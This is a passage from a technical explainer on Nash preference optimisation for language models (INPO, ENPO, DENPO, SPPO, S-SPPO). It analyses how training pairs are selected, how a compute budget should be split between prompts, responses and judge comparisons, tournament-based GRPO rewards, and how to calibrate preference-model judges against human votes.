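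Reusing old pairs can therefore reverse an update. Suppose an older policy gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Against that policy, B's win rate is 0.45 and C's is 0.43, so the old pairs would raise B relative to C. Against the current policy, the win rates are 0.39 and 0.49, so the exact update would lower B relative to C. If the two responses in a pair come from different policies, the loss mixes win rates against both. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies INPO's technique to an update that uses win rates against the previous policy, π_{t−1}, so it draws its pairs from π_{t−1}.

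Selecting the best and worst of K responses breaks the identity even when all K come from the current policy. Suppose K is so large that the run always selects A as the best response and B as the worst. The correct target for this pair is 0.18η, but newly sampled verdicts on it would average 0.30η, because the run has no verdicts on A against C or B against C to correct them. If the run also discards every pair in which A loses, the average rises to 0.50η. C appears in no pair, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on A and B.

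Thresholded labels cause a different error, because the loss then trains towards differences in h(y), the average thresholded label, instead of differences in p(y). The proof still holds, since it works for any labels that add up to one when the responses swap places. In the example, the update favours C over A by 0.05η when it should favour A over C by 0.08η.

### How INPO's experiments choose their pairs

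INPO's experiments do not meet the conditions of its proof. Zhang and colleagues train a model based on Llama 3 8B for three iterations, with new prompts each time. For each prompt, they generate eight responses from the current policy and keep only the best and the worst. When a preference model is the judge, they find these two through a knockout tournament, then compare them directly and discard the pair unless the supposed best response wins. When a reward model is the judge, they take the responses with the highest and lowest scores.

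The tournament also has a rule for ties. A sampled verdict always has a winner, so this rule suggests that the preference model's verdicts are deterministic. If so, the labels are thresholded too. The actual procedure pushes the best and worst responses apart by a fixed target of η/2, which is not guaranteed to match the difference in their win rates.

In the first iteration, the first gradient step on such a pair has the same direction as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on preferred and rejected responses under the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods raise the winner's log-probability and lower the loser's with equal weight. They later diverge because DPO's logistic loss keeps widening the gap between the two log-probabilities, while INPO's squared loss has a finite target for that gap.

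INPO nevertheless scored well. The table shows results when the preference model was the judge during training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a length-corrected win rate against reference answers, and Arena-Hard measures a win rate on 500 difficult technical questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 |
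| INPO without the KL penalty | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 |

The KL penalty explains only about one point of INPO's lead over SPPO. The lead was also smaller when training began from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through preference training. From that model, INPO scored 41.8 to SPPO's 39.2 on AlpacaEval and 42.5 to 37.9 on Arena-Hard.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that INPO may benefit from avoiding errors in estimated win rates. The comparison can't confirm this, because INPO replaces the estimates with a constant target on selected pairs, and the methods also select pairs differently. A direct test, which their experiments do not include, would compare training on two random responses per prompt with sampled verdicts against training on the same pairs with both win rates estimated.

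### More opponents in the loss, but not in the verdicts

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to several opponents, such as earlier versions of the policy. Their exact update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' policies and gives more weight to responses with higher average win rates against those opponents. To avoid estimating these win rates, they replace the difference between two responses' win rates with a constant, as INPO does. They write the constant as 1/(2η), but η is the step size that multiplies the win rate in their update, so the constant should be η/2.

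The proof concerns pairs from the current policy and win rates against that policy, so the constant does not replace the average win rate against older opponents. Suppose the opponents are the current policy of the running example and the older one that gave B half the time, with equal weight. C's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.04, but training on pairs from the current policy targets a difference of 0.10. The older policies still affect the result through their log-probabilities, which keep the new policy close to them. Estimating win rates against them would require comparisons with responses they generate.

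In the version they call TD-MNPO, Wu, Huang and colleagues use a weighted mixture of past policies and a more general target, η times a "target reward gap". This gap can come from a reward model's scores, and the constant is a special case. In their main experiments, a reward model supplies the training preferences, so these follow a single ranking and contain no cycles.

With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, TD-MNPO scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1 and 48.0 for INPO. Going from two players to three raised the AlpacaEval score from 54.3 to 57.3, and a fourth player added only 0.2. INPO counts as a three-player method in this scheme because its loss includes both the current and the reference policy. The results support adding past policies to the loss, but they do not show that a constant is a good substitute for win rates against those policies.

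### When the current policy never produces the useful response

The identity guarantees an unbiased gradient, but a finite run may never sample the responses that matter. Nan and colleagues prove that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. Their example has one prompt and three responses. Response 1 always beats response 2, response 2 always beats response 3, and responses 1 and 3 tie. The reference policy generates responses 1 and 3 with probability ε = exp(−1/(4β)) each, and response 2 with probability 1 − 2ε.

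INPO starts from the reference policy. As long as it samples only response 2, both responses in every pair are identical, so f(y) − f(y') is zero for every possible policy and the loss is constant. Every policy then minimises the loss, so INPO can return the reference policy unchanged. A round with n pairs produces response 1 or 3 with probability at most 4nε. Over rounds 0 to T, the chance of sampling either is at most 4n(T + 1)ε. For β = 0.01, ε is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and a run that draws 900 million pairs has at least a 95 percent chance of sampling only response 2.

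The reference policy is far from the equilibrium in this example. A rival policy that always gives response 1 beats it almost every time and has a KL penalty of only β log(1/ε) = 0.25. The rival's payoff is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.5 at equilibrium, and the duality gap with the penalty included stays near 0.5.

More precise win rates would not help, because a run that compared every response with a thousand opponents from the current policy would still compare response 2 with itself. The lower bound therefore applies to sampling only from the current policy, whether training uses win rates or single verdicts.

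The exponential growth also depends on how Nan and colleagues build the example, in which a smaller β makes the useful response rarer. If a useful response had a fixed probability of one in a thousand, a few thousand samples would nearly always include it, whatever the value of β. Training on similar responses to other prompts can also make a language model more likely to produce a rare response, but the example has only one prompt. The result is best read as a warning about cases where the starting model almost never gives a strong response and the penalty is too weak to keep the equilibrium from relying on it.

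### ENPO brings the estimates back

Nan and colleagues' solution, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the explorer, to produce responses that the current policy rarely gives. Its training pairs therefore no longer consist of two samples from the current policy. INPO's identity does not apply to them, so ENPO has to estimate win rates again. Round t has four steps:

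1. ENPO generates t new pairs, each with one response from the earlier policy π_{t−2} and one from the explorer, and adds them to all the pairs from previous rounds.
2. It estimates the win rate of every stored response against the current policy π_{t−1}, using t fresh opponents per response and one sampled verdict on each.
3. It fits the new policy π_t to the differences between these win rates. An added term rewards high probability on t recent samples from π_{t−1}, which keeps the new policy close to the current one.
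4. It searches for an alternative policy that is hard to distinguish from π_t on the stored pairs, along with an explorer whose responses would reveal the largest difference between the two.

The second step takes many verdicts because every stored response needs a new estimate whenever the current policy changes. By round t, ENPO has stored t(t + 1) responses and needs t²(t + 1) verdicts to score them. Round 10 needs 1,100 verdicts, round 100 needs about a million, and the first 100 rounds together need about 26 million. Nan and colleagues did not try to minimise this number and say that better sampling could reduce it.

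In return, ENPO has a guarantee without the exponential factor. Regret is the total advantage that the best fixed rival would have had over the policies from all T rounds, including the KL penalty. With high probability, it is at most

((1 + 2 exp(η(2V + 1)))/η) · (V/β + 20√(SλT)).

V/β limits how far the log-probabilities of any two allowed policies can differ. S measures how hard it is for sampled pairs to cover the possible disagreements between policies. λ grows as 1/β², up to logarithmic factors, and the proof sets η to 2β/(1 + 4β²). For small β, the regret therefore grows roughly as √T/β², and the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T.

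The guarantee assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and every exact update. A weaker version drops the second requirement for policies already close to the equilibrium. The constants are also so large that, with β = 0.1, V = 1.25 and S at its minimum of 1, the formula brings the average regret below 0.5 only after more than 10 trillion rounds. Like the lower bound, the result describes how the difficulty scales with β, but a developer cannot use it to choose the number of samples.

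A second algorithm, BENPO, has regret that grows as log T instead of √T. It fits an explicit preference model, solves for that model's equilibrium in each round, and compares a response from the resulting policy with the response whose outcome is most uncertain. Nan and colleagues present it as a theoretical algorithm because solving for an equilibrium over all possible responses is impractical for a language model.

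### The practical version and its scores

For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simpler method called Direct ENPO (DENPO). It generates one response from the learner and one from the explorer for each prompt, and compares each response with the same four opponents from the current policy. It then uses the difference between their average verdicts in place of the difference between their win rates. For random pairs in the three-response example, four shared opponents would give a mean squared error of about 0.12 with sampled verdicts. This is half the error of INPO's single verdict, but it takes eight times as many verdicts.

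DENPO also replaces the search for an explorer. In each pair, it relabels as the "winner" the response whose log-probability rose more in the latest update, then trains the explorer on these labels with a DPO loss. This moves the explorer further in the direction the learner just moved, while a penalty keeps it near the previous policy. ENPO's guarantee does not cover this shortcut, which is unlikely to find responses as rare as those in the lower bound.

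The experiments start from Llama 3 8B Instruct and run for three iterations of 20,000 prompts. INPO keeps its selected pairs. The table gives averages over three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge and GPT-4o mini as the Arena-Hard judge. The starting model scores 28.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.4 on Arena-Hard.

| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
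|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 267 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 533 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 1,067 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

At the smallest step size, the methods score about the same, so four extra opponents and an explorer bring no visible benefit. As the step size grows, INPO gets worse and ends up below the starting model, while DENPO mostly improves. INPO's fixed target may be part of the reason. At η = 1,067, that target is a difference of 533 for every pair, whereas DENPO's target is zero when both responses win equally often against the four opponents. The term that keeps DENPO close to its current policy could also explain the different results, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

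When each method uses its best step size, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The standard deviations across DENPO's three runs are 1.5 and 2.2 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. A reward model provided the feedback in these runs too, so the experiments do not test cyclic preferences, where single labels are most misleading.

DENPO and INPO both generate eight responses per prompt, and DENPO uses eight comparisons to INPO's ten. But DENPO trains two policies, so an iteration takes about 16 GPU-hours instead of 7. To compare the methods at roughly equal compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six iterations. Its scores fell sharply by the end, but its best earlier checkpoints reached 45.2 on AlpacaEval and 51.8 on Arena-Hard, against 46.5 and 54.0 for DENPO in the matching run. DENPO therefore led the best INPO checkpoints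 by 1.3 and 2.2 points in this single run.

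## How should a fixed budget be divided among prompts, responses and comparisons?

A training run spends its budget on generating responses, judging pairs of them and training on the ones it keeps. If the judge is a small model, the budget can cover comparing each response with several others, which is often worthwhile. If the judge is a very large model or a person, it is usually best to compare each response with only one other and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts.

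### Three separate costs

Comparing all pairs among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 judgements, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. This comes to 10 or 20 judgements for K = 5, 28 or 56 for K = 8, and 2,016 or 4,032 for K = 64. Each comparison counts for both responses because their preference probabilities add up to one. All-pairs judging therefore gives each response K − 1 opponents for (K − 1)/2 judgements per response, if each pair is judged once. Comparing each response with M separate opponents takes M judgements per response and requires generating those opponents first.

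To estimate the normaliser Z, Wu and colleagues would compare B new responses with all K responses in the batch, which takes about K·B extra judgements. With K = 5 and B = 20, that is 100 extra judgements per prompt, ten times as many as for the batch itself. SPPO avoids them by using the constant η/2.

A rough count of computation shows which cost matters most. The compute a language model uses per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Let one unit be the compute that a policy with 8 billion parameters needs to read one response. Ignoring the prompt's own text, the costs are then:

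- generating a response: at least 1 unit, and usually more in running time, because the model writes one token at a time;
- training on a response: about 4 units, of which 3 are for computing and applying the gradient and 1 is for the response's probability under the old policy;
- comparing two responses with PairRM, SPPO's judge with 0.4 billion parameters: about 0.1 units.

For each prompt, SPPO generates five responses, compares ten pairs and trains on two responses. These steps take about 5, 1 and 8 units of compute, respectively. Judging makes up only about 7 percent of the total because the judge is a small model. Scoring the two selected responses against five held-out opponents would add 5 units for generating the opponents and 1 for judging.

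### The best number of opponents

Suppose a run wants to learn how often judges prefer short answers. For each of N prompts, it takes one short response, estimates its win rate from M fresh opponents, and averages the results over prompts. The variance of that average is

V = (s_b² + s_w²/M) / N.

Here s_b² is the variance of the true win rates between prompts, and s_w² is the variance of a single comparison within a prompt. The total cost is

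C = N(c_b + M·c_w),

where c_b is the cost of generating and training on the scored response for one more prompt, and c_w is the cost of generating and judging one more opponent. Solving the second equation for N and substituting it into the first gives

V = (s_b² c_b + s_w² c_w + M s_b² c_w + s_w² c_b/M) / C.

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on M. One grows with M and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

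M = √( s_w² c_b / (s_b² c_w) ).

This formula does not depend on the budget C, so a larger budget should increase the number of prompts and leave the number of opponents for each response unchanged.

Suppose the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts, so s_b² = 0.04. In the three-response example, s_w² for response A is 0.024 with a soft label and 0.245 with a sampled verdict. With PairRM as the judge, c_b is 5 units and c_w is 1.1. The best M is then 1.7 for soft labels and 5.3 for sampled verdicts. Sampled verdicts have about ten times the variance, but the best number of opponents is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large, because part of the budget is better spent on new prompts.

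The table shows the standard deviation of the average win rate, in percentage points, for a budget of 10,000 units.

| Opponents (M) | Prompts | Soft labels | Sampled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,639 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1,389 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1,064 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 725 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 442 | 0.97 | 1.12 |

The exact number of opponents matters little near the optimum. With sampled verdicts, four and eight opponents give about the same error, but using only one increases it by a third.

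The formula assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, but Wu and colleagues have about 60,000, and a run that has used all its prompts can only add responses or opponents. The formula also measures the error of an average over prompts, whereas a run that selects the best and worst responses, or memorises individual targets, needs accurate win rates for single responses and so more opponents. It does not account for bias from thresholded labels or a faulty judge. The two variances are unknown at the start and change as the policy changes. A small pilot with at least two opponents per response can estimate both, since the spread within each prompt gives s_w² and the remaining spread between prompts gives s_b².

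### Small models, large models and people

The judge affects the result through c_w. The next table keeps the same variances and 8-billion-parameter policy but assumes that the judge reads each pair once and writes almost nothing.

| Judge's parameters | Cost of one comparison | Cost of one more opponent (c_w) | Best M, soft labels | Best M, sampled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
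| 8 billion | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 72 billion | 18 | 19 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

M must be a whole number, and for the largest judge it should be 1 with either kind of label. Having the judge compare each pair in both orders or write out its reasoning uses even more of the budget per comparison.

For all-pairs judging, the ratio of judging compute to generation compute is (K − 1) times the judge's size divided by the policy's size. With K = 8 and a policy of 8 billion parameters, the ratio is 0.35 for PairRM, the smallest judge in the table, and 63 for the largest, so judging can take up most of the budget when the judge is large.

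A second opponent is worthwhile only if c_w is less than s_w²/(2s_b²) times c_b, as comparing the variance at M = 1 and M = 2 shows. With sampled verdicts and the variances above, this limit is about 3.1 times the cost of generating and training on one response. Paying a person to read two long responses will nearly always cost more than that. Human annotators are therefore best used to give one verdict on one pair per prompt, over as many prompts as possible. INPO's single-pair loss needs this same kind of data.

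### Judging fewer pairs

If the budget doesn't cover comparing all pairs, a run can compare only some of them or score each response separately. The table counts judgements with the two responses shown in one order only.

| Method | K = 8 | K = 64 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 2,016 | A win rate for every response |
| Random subset, 4 opponents each | 16 | 128 | A noisier win rate for every response |
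| Knockout for best and worst | 11 | 95 | Two responses, without win rates |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 126 | An approximate ranking |
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 64 | All pairwise probabilities, without cycles |

One way to compare each response with a random subset of the others is to arrange them all in a random circle and pair each one with its nearest neighbours on both sides. The estimates stay unbiased because the choice of pairs does not depend on any verdict. With 64 responses to one prompt and eight opponents each, this takes 256 judgements. Judging all pairs among nine responses to each of seven prompts also gives every response eight opponents, but it takes 252 judgements and covers seven prompts for about the same money. A large batch is still useful for finding a rare, unusually good response.

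For INPO, Zhang and colleagues run a knockout tournament among eight responses, starting with four pairs. They then compare the four winners with each other until one remains, and the four losers until one has lost every comparison. This takes ten comparisons, and an eleventh checks that the final winner beats the final loser. For K responses, where K is a power of two, the total is 3K/2 − 1.

A knockout tournament finds candidates for the best and worst response, but it measures win rates poorly. The winner has always won every match, and later opponents are not random draws from the policy. One unlucky verdict can also eliminate a strong response. A response with an 80 percent chance of beating each opponent has only a 51 percent chance of winning three rounds in a row.

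With cyclic preferences, the draw can decide which response wins a tournament, even when the judge is deterministic. In the running example, a batch might contain A, B, B and C, with a judge that always picks the majority's favourite. If the first round pairs A with C and the two Bs with each other, C beats A and then B beats C. B wins the tournament, although it has the lowest true win rate of the three. Under either of the other two possible draws, A wins.

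**Active choice of pairs.** A run could also use early verdicts to decide where to collect more, as the bandit method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* does for items with noisy scores. However, stopping early can bias the estimated win rate. Suppose a run samples two verdicts on a response, stops if they agree, and samples two more if they don't. It uses 2.6 verdicts on average, but a response with a true win rate of 0.80 gets an average estimate of 0.85. Estimating the win rate from a fresh set of verdicts removes this bias, as held-out opponents do.

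Active selection can reduce the amount of training, which is the largest item in SPPO's rough budget. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) score every sampled response with a reward model and then train on a small subset. They keep the response with the highest reward and several poor ones that differ in meaning. In one version, they group the responses by similarity and take the worst from each group. The method does not reduce the amount of judging, because every response still needs a score.

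A scalar reward model processes each response once, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the K scores into a preference probability for every pair. A pairwise judge that compares all pairs processes each response K − 1 times, so for K = 64 it processes 63 times as much response text as the scalar model. Pairwise judges that generate written verdicts need computation that grows quadratically with K, and *IRPM* (2026) proposes a scalar scorer, trained on pairwise data, to avoid this.

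Scoring responses individually takes fewer judge calls than comparing them in pairs, but it rules out cyclic preferences, and the scores may be worse than direct comparisons for other reasons too. Zhang and colleagues trained INPO with a reward model, which scores responses, and with a preference model, which compares them, both built on Llama 3. The reward model needed eight scores per prompt, and the preference model needed eleven comparisons. With the reward model, INPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 34.7 on Arena-Hard, 5.0 and 3.1 points lower than with the preference model. The preference model was also more accurate on a separate benchmark, so cycles may not explain the gap.

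Scores from a general language model can also be noisy. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored a group of responses to one example query several times. The scores for the same response varied about as much between repetitions as the scores of different responses did. They argue that this gets worse during training, because the responses become more alike while the judge's noise remains.

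### Win rates within a group as rewards

Several recent methods use comparisons within a batch as rewards for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. If each response's reward is its average preference probability against the other K − 1 responses, the group's mean reward is always one half, so GRPO weights each response by its estimated win rate minus one half. SPPO uses the same margin multiplied by (K − 1)/K, because it also compares each response with itself.

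Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, find that GRPO amplifies within-group win rates by K/(K − 1) relative to a reward that depends only on the response itself, where K is the number of responses in the group. The factor is 2 for K = 2 and 1.14 for K = 8. It changes only the step size if the win rate is the whole reward, but it gives the win rate extra weight if the reward includes another term, such as one for correct formatting.

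Gao and colleagues note that no policy can raise the group's total win rate, since that total is fixed. This is a problem only if the goal is to raise that total. The multiplicative-weights update instead uses each response's own win rate against the current policy, and GRPO's update has the same direction on average.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gao and colleagues point out that with two responses, this leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A run that used part of its budget to get soft labels therefore ends up training on hard ones.

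The methods differ mainly in how many pairs they judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method, compares all pairs and uses the win rates as rewards. Writing-Zero compares each response with a random reference and gives it a positive or negative reward. If the reference comes from the current policy, this estimates the win rate from one opponent.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, measured how long training took with several designs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt and the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model as the judge. Their tournaments are knockouts with a new random draw each time, and a response earns one point per win. The table gives the training time and the score on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks, after the first pass through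 the data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| All-pairs win rate | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

The number of judge calls does not predict running time well here. One tournament makes fewer calls than separate scoring but takes five times as long. Going from one tournament to four adds 21 calls per prompt but only 13 hours. Comparison prompts contain at least two long reports, and each tournament round must wait for the previous one. These may explain part of the difference, but Yang, Chen and colleagues do not break the time down.

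The best number of tournaments is unclear from the scores. Three tournaments did better than four after the first pass, but after the second pass four scored 55.0 and three scored 47.8. Such a large reversal suggests that much of the difference is due to chance. The same 72-billion-parameter model was also the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect preferences specific to that model.

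ArenaRL compares five ways of choosing pairs, again with eight responses per prompt. Each response is a full attempt at a travel-planning task, with reasoning and calls to tools such as search. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. In the anchor design, the judge compares each of seven sampled responses with one that the policy generates by always taking the most probable token. The seeded knockout starts with the same seven comparisons and uses the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. A Swiss tournament pairs responses with equal records in each round, and double elimination removes a response after two losses.

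| Design | Pairs | Judge calls | Average win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9 |

The model scored 16.4 before this training, so every design helped. The seeded knockout scored nearly as high as comparing all pairs and used half the calls. But the ranking of the designs is uncertain, because the test set has only 250 prompts and each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

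None of the five designs uses expected win rates as rewards. Even the all-pairs version uses a thresholded label for each pair, counting only which response scored higher. ArenaRL then converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, so a group of eight nearly equal responses produces as strong an update as a group with large differences in quality.

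In ArenaRL, larger groups of responses gave better results. With the seeded knockout, the average win rate rose from 20.8% with two responses per prompt to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. A group of sixteen needs 30 pairs instead of the 120 in an all-pairs design, but the run has to generate and train on twice as many responses as with groups of eight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not hold the total budget fixed, so using the extra budget for more prompts might have helped as much.

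## What happens when the preference model is itself wrong?

Sampling more opponents brings a response's estimated win rate closer to the preference model's win rate, which can differ from people's. Suppose people prefer a response to each of its opponents with probability 0.6, but the preference model assigns 0.9. The model's soft labels then average 0.9, an error of 0.30, whether the run uses one opponent or a thousand. An estimate from three random human votes has a typical error of 0.28, which is slightly smaller.

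### Confidence errors in soft and thresholded labels

In this example the model predicts the right favourite and gets only the size of the majority wrong. With soft labels, this error changes the regression target from 0.1η to 0.4η. If training includes a KL penalty, it also changes the final policy. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.1, the favourite's equilibrium probability becomes 0.98 instead of 0.73. Verdicts sampled from the model have the same average as its soft labels, so they have the same bias.

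A smaller step size could compensate for overconfidence that multiplied every margin by the same factor, but a margin of 0.3 cannot grow fourfold because no probability exceeds one. More realistically, overconfidence multiplies the log-odds by a constant factor. The log-odds of 0.9 are 5.4 times those of 0.6, and the same factor turns the probabilities in the three-response example from 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.999, 0.99 and 0.90. The table gives the win rates with unlimited opponents. Its last column shows the duality gap, under people's true preferences, of the policy that is the equilibrium under the labels.

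| Labels | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Overconfident soft labels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Thresholded labels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The preference model gets A's win rate right because it exaggerates both A's wins over B and A's losses to C, and the two errors cancel. Its estimate of C's win rate is 0.06 too high, so training would raise C's probability when it should slightly lower it. Even perfect training on the overconfident labels would remove less than a third of the starting policy's duality gap of 0.14.

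Rounding the preference model's probability to 0 or 1 gives a label that depends only on which response the model favours, not on how confident it is. This can help when the model is too cautious. If people prefer a response with probability 0.9 and the model reports 0.6, the soft label is off by 0.3 and the rounded label by only 0.1. But rounding discards the margin, which biases the win-rate estimate even when the preference model is perfect. If the model picks the right favourite but is overconfident, the rounded label for that pair is further from the truth than the soft one. Rounding also magnifies any small error that changes the favourite.

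### Recalibrating with human votes

Recalibration corrects the size of the preference model's margin without discarding it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a number T, chosen to fit human votes on a separate set of pairs. In the example, T = 5.4 turns 0.9 back into 0.6 and also restores the other two probabilities. This takes few votes compared with labelling the training data. If people vote on 1,000 pairs that the model scores at about 0.9, the share of votes that agree with the model is accurate to within about three percentage points. The correction then applies to every later comparison, and SPPO makes about 200,000 of these per iteration. A run that can only sample a judge's verdicts could get the same effect by raising the sampling temperature to T, as long as the judge still answers with one of the two verdicts.

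Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They simulated a population by asking a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to vote ten times on each pair while playing different people. Temperature scaling reduced the mean squared error between Gemma's probabilities and the vote shares from 0.116 to 0.084. Agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7 percent, because temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which doesn't change which response is favoured. A method that estimates the judge's bias from an empty input, without using any votes, increased the error to 0.138.

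Retraining the judge can also correct which response it favours. Li and colleagues trained Gemma to state the probability q that a response is preferred and rewarded it with 1 − (q − v)², where v is a single 0/1 vote. On average this reward is highest when q is the true probability. If 60 percent of people prefer a response, answering 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and answering 0.9 earns 0.67. The error fell to 0.076 and agreement rose to 87.1 percent. This training, with one vote on each of 50,000 prompts, did better than supervised training with ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, though the difference in training method may explain part of that. The votes came from a language model, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a given distribution of preferences, but not that it learned human preferences.

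*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) tried to match human votes using language-model judges. The judges rated 55 models on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. With thresholded labels, eight judges mostly ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. They rated strong models too high and weak models too low. Thresholding discarded the size of the differences between the judges' scores, which were much smaller between two strong models than between a strong and a weak one. Converting score differences into probabilities instead, with one temperature fitted to human votes, reduced the average error to 17.9 points. These are ratings of whole models, but a response's win rate is also an average over comparisons, and thresholding distorts it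 in a similar way.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares several more flexible corrections on scores combined from panels of judges, and recommends Platt scaling as the most robust default. Platt scaling adds an offset to the rescaled log-odds, which corrects errors that are larger in one direction than the other. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, memorised the calibration data when the scores took only a few distinct values. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses histogram binning, which groups predictions of similar size and replaces each with the frequency observed in its group. Platt scaling's offset has a drawback for win rates, because the probabilities for a pair in its two orders no longer add up to one unless the run averages over both orders. Several results in earlier sections depend on that sum.

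*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) finds that temperature scaling removes nearly all the miscalibration of judges that compare summaries, but that each quality they judge needs its own temperature. It also shows that rescaling doesn't change the ranking from a soft Bradley–Terry fit. Rescaling can still change a policy update. In the three-response example, it moves C's win rate from 0.55 back to 0.49, which reverses C's update.

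A calibrated preference model can still be wrong about individual pairs, because calibration only concerns the average over pairs with the same score. For example, a model might give 0.75 to every favourite when people prefer half of those favourites with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.55. That model is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every pair. A calibration correction can also become inaccurate as the policy changes. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, fitted a temperature for PairRM to human comparisons of summaries. On summaries from newly trained policies, PairRM's log-odds still averaged about 3 in absolute value, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Checking whether that confidence is justified would require new human votes on those summaries.

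### S-SPPO: shrinking the target for similar responses

The preference model PairRM can give a large margin between two responses that mean almost the same thing, perhaps because of noise. SPPO then trains the language model to make one response much more likely than the other. *S-SPPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this problem without human votes.

The method measures similarity with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The similarity S of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists, with negative values set to zero, so it runs from 0 to 1. After choosing the best and worst of five responses as SPPO does, the method replaces each one's estimated win rate with

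½ + (1 − S) · (p̂ − ½).

A response with an estimated win rate of 0.9 keeps that value if S = 0, drops to 0.70 if S = 0.5, and drops to 0.54 if S = 0.9. With η = 1,000, raising S from 0 to 0.9 reduces the regression target from 400 to 40.

The method's second part adds a penalty to the loss when the policy's internal representations of the two responses point in similar directions. This is meant to stop the model from treating different responses as the same, which *S-SPPO* describes as a risk when many targets are close to zero.

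The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Target calibration | Representation penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Yes | No | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| No | Yes | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

At round three, target calibration alone added 1.4 points, and both parts of the method together added 2.7. Two other encoders gave final scores of 46.9 and 47.7, so the result does not depend much on how the method measures similarity. On Arena-Hard, the full method rose from 30.0 to 31.5 over the three rounds, while SPPO fell from 31.0 to 29.8. The extra computation takes about five seconds in a 66-minute iteration.

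These gains are modest relative to the uncertainty. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, although comparing two models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise. The table gives one score per setting, and its first row comes from SPPO's released models instead of a new run, so small differences in the training set-up may also contribute to the gains. Responses also became longer, averaging 2,287 characters against SPPO's 2,128. This may be why the 5.4-point gap in raw win rate is twice the gap after AlpacaEval's correction for length.

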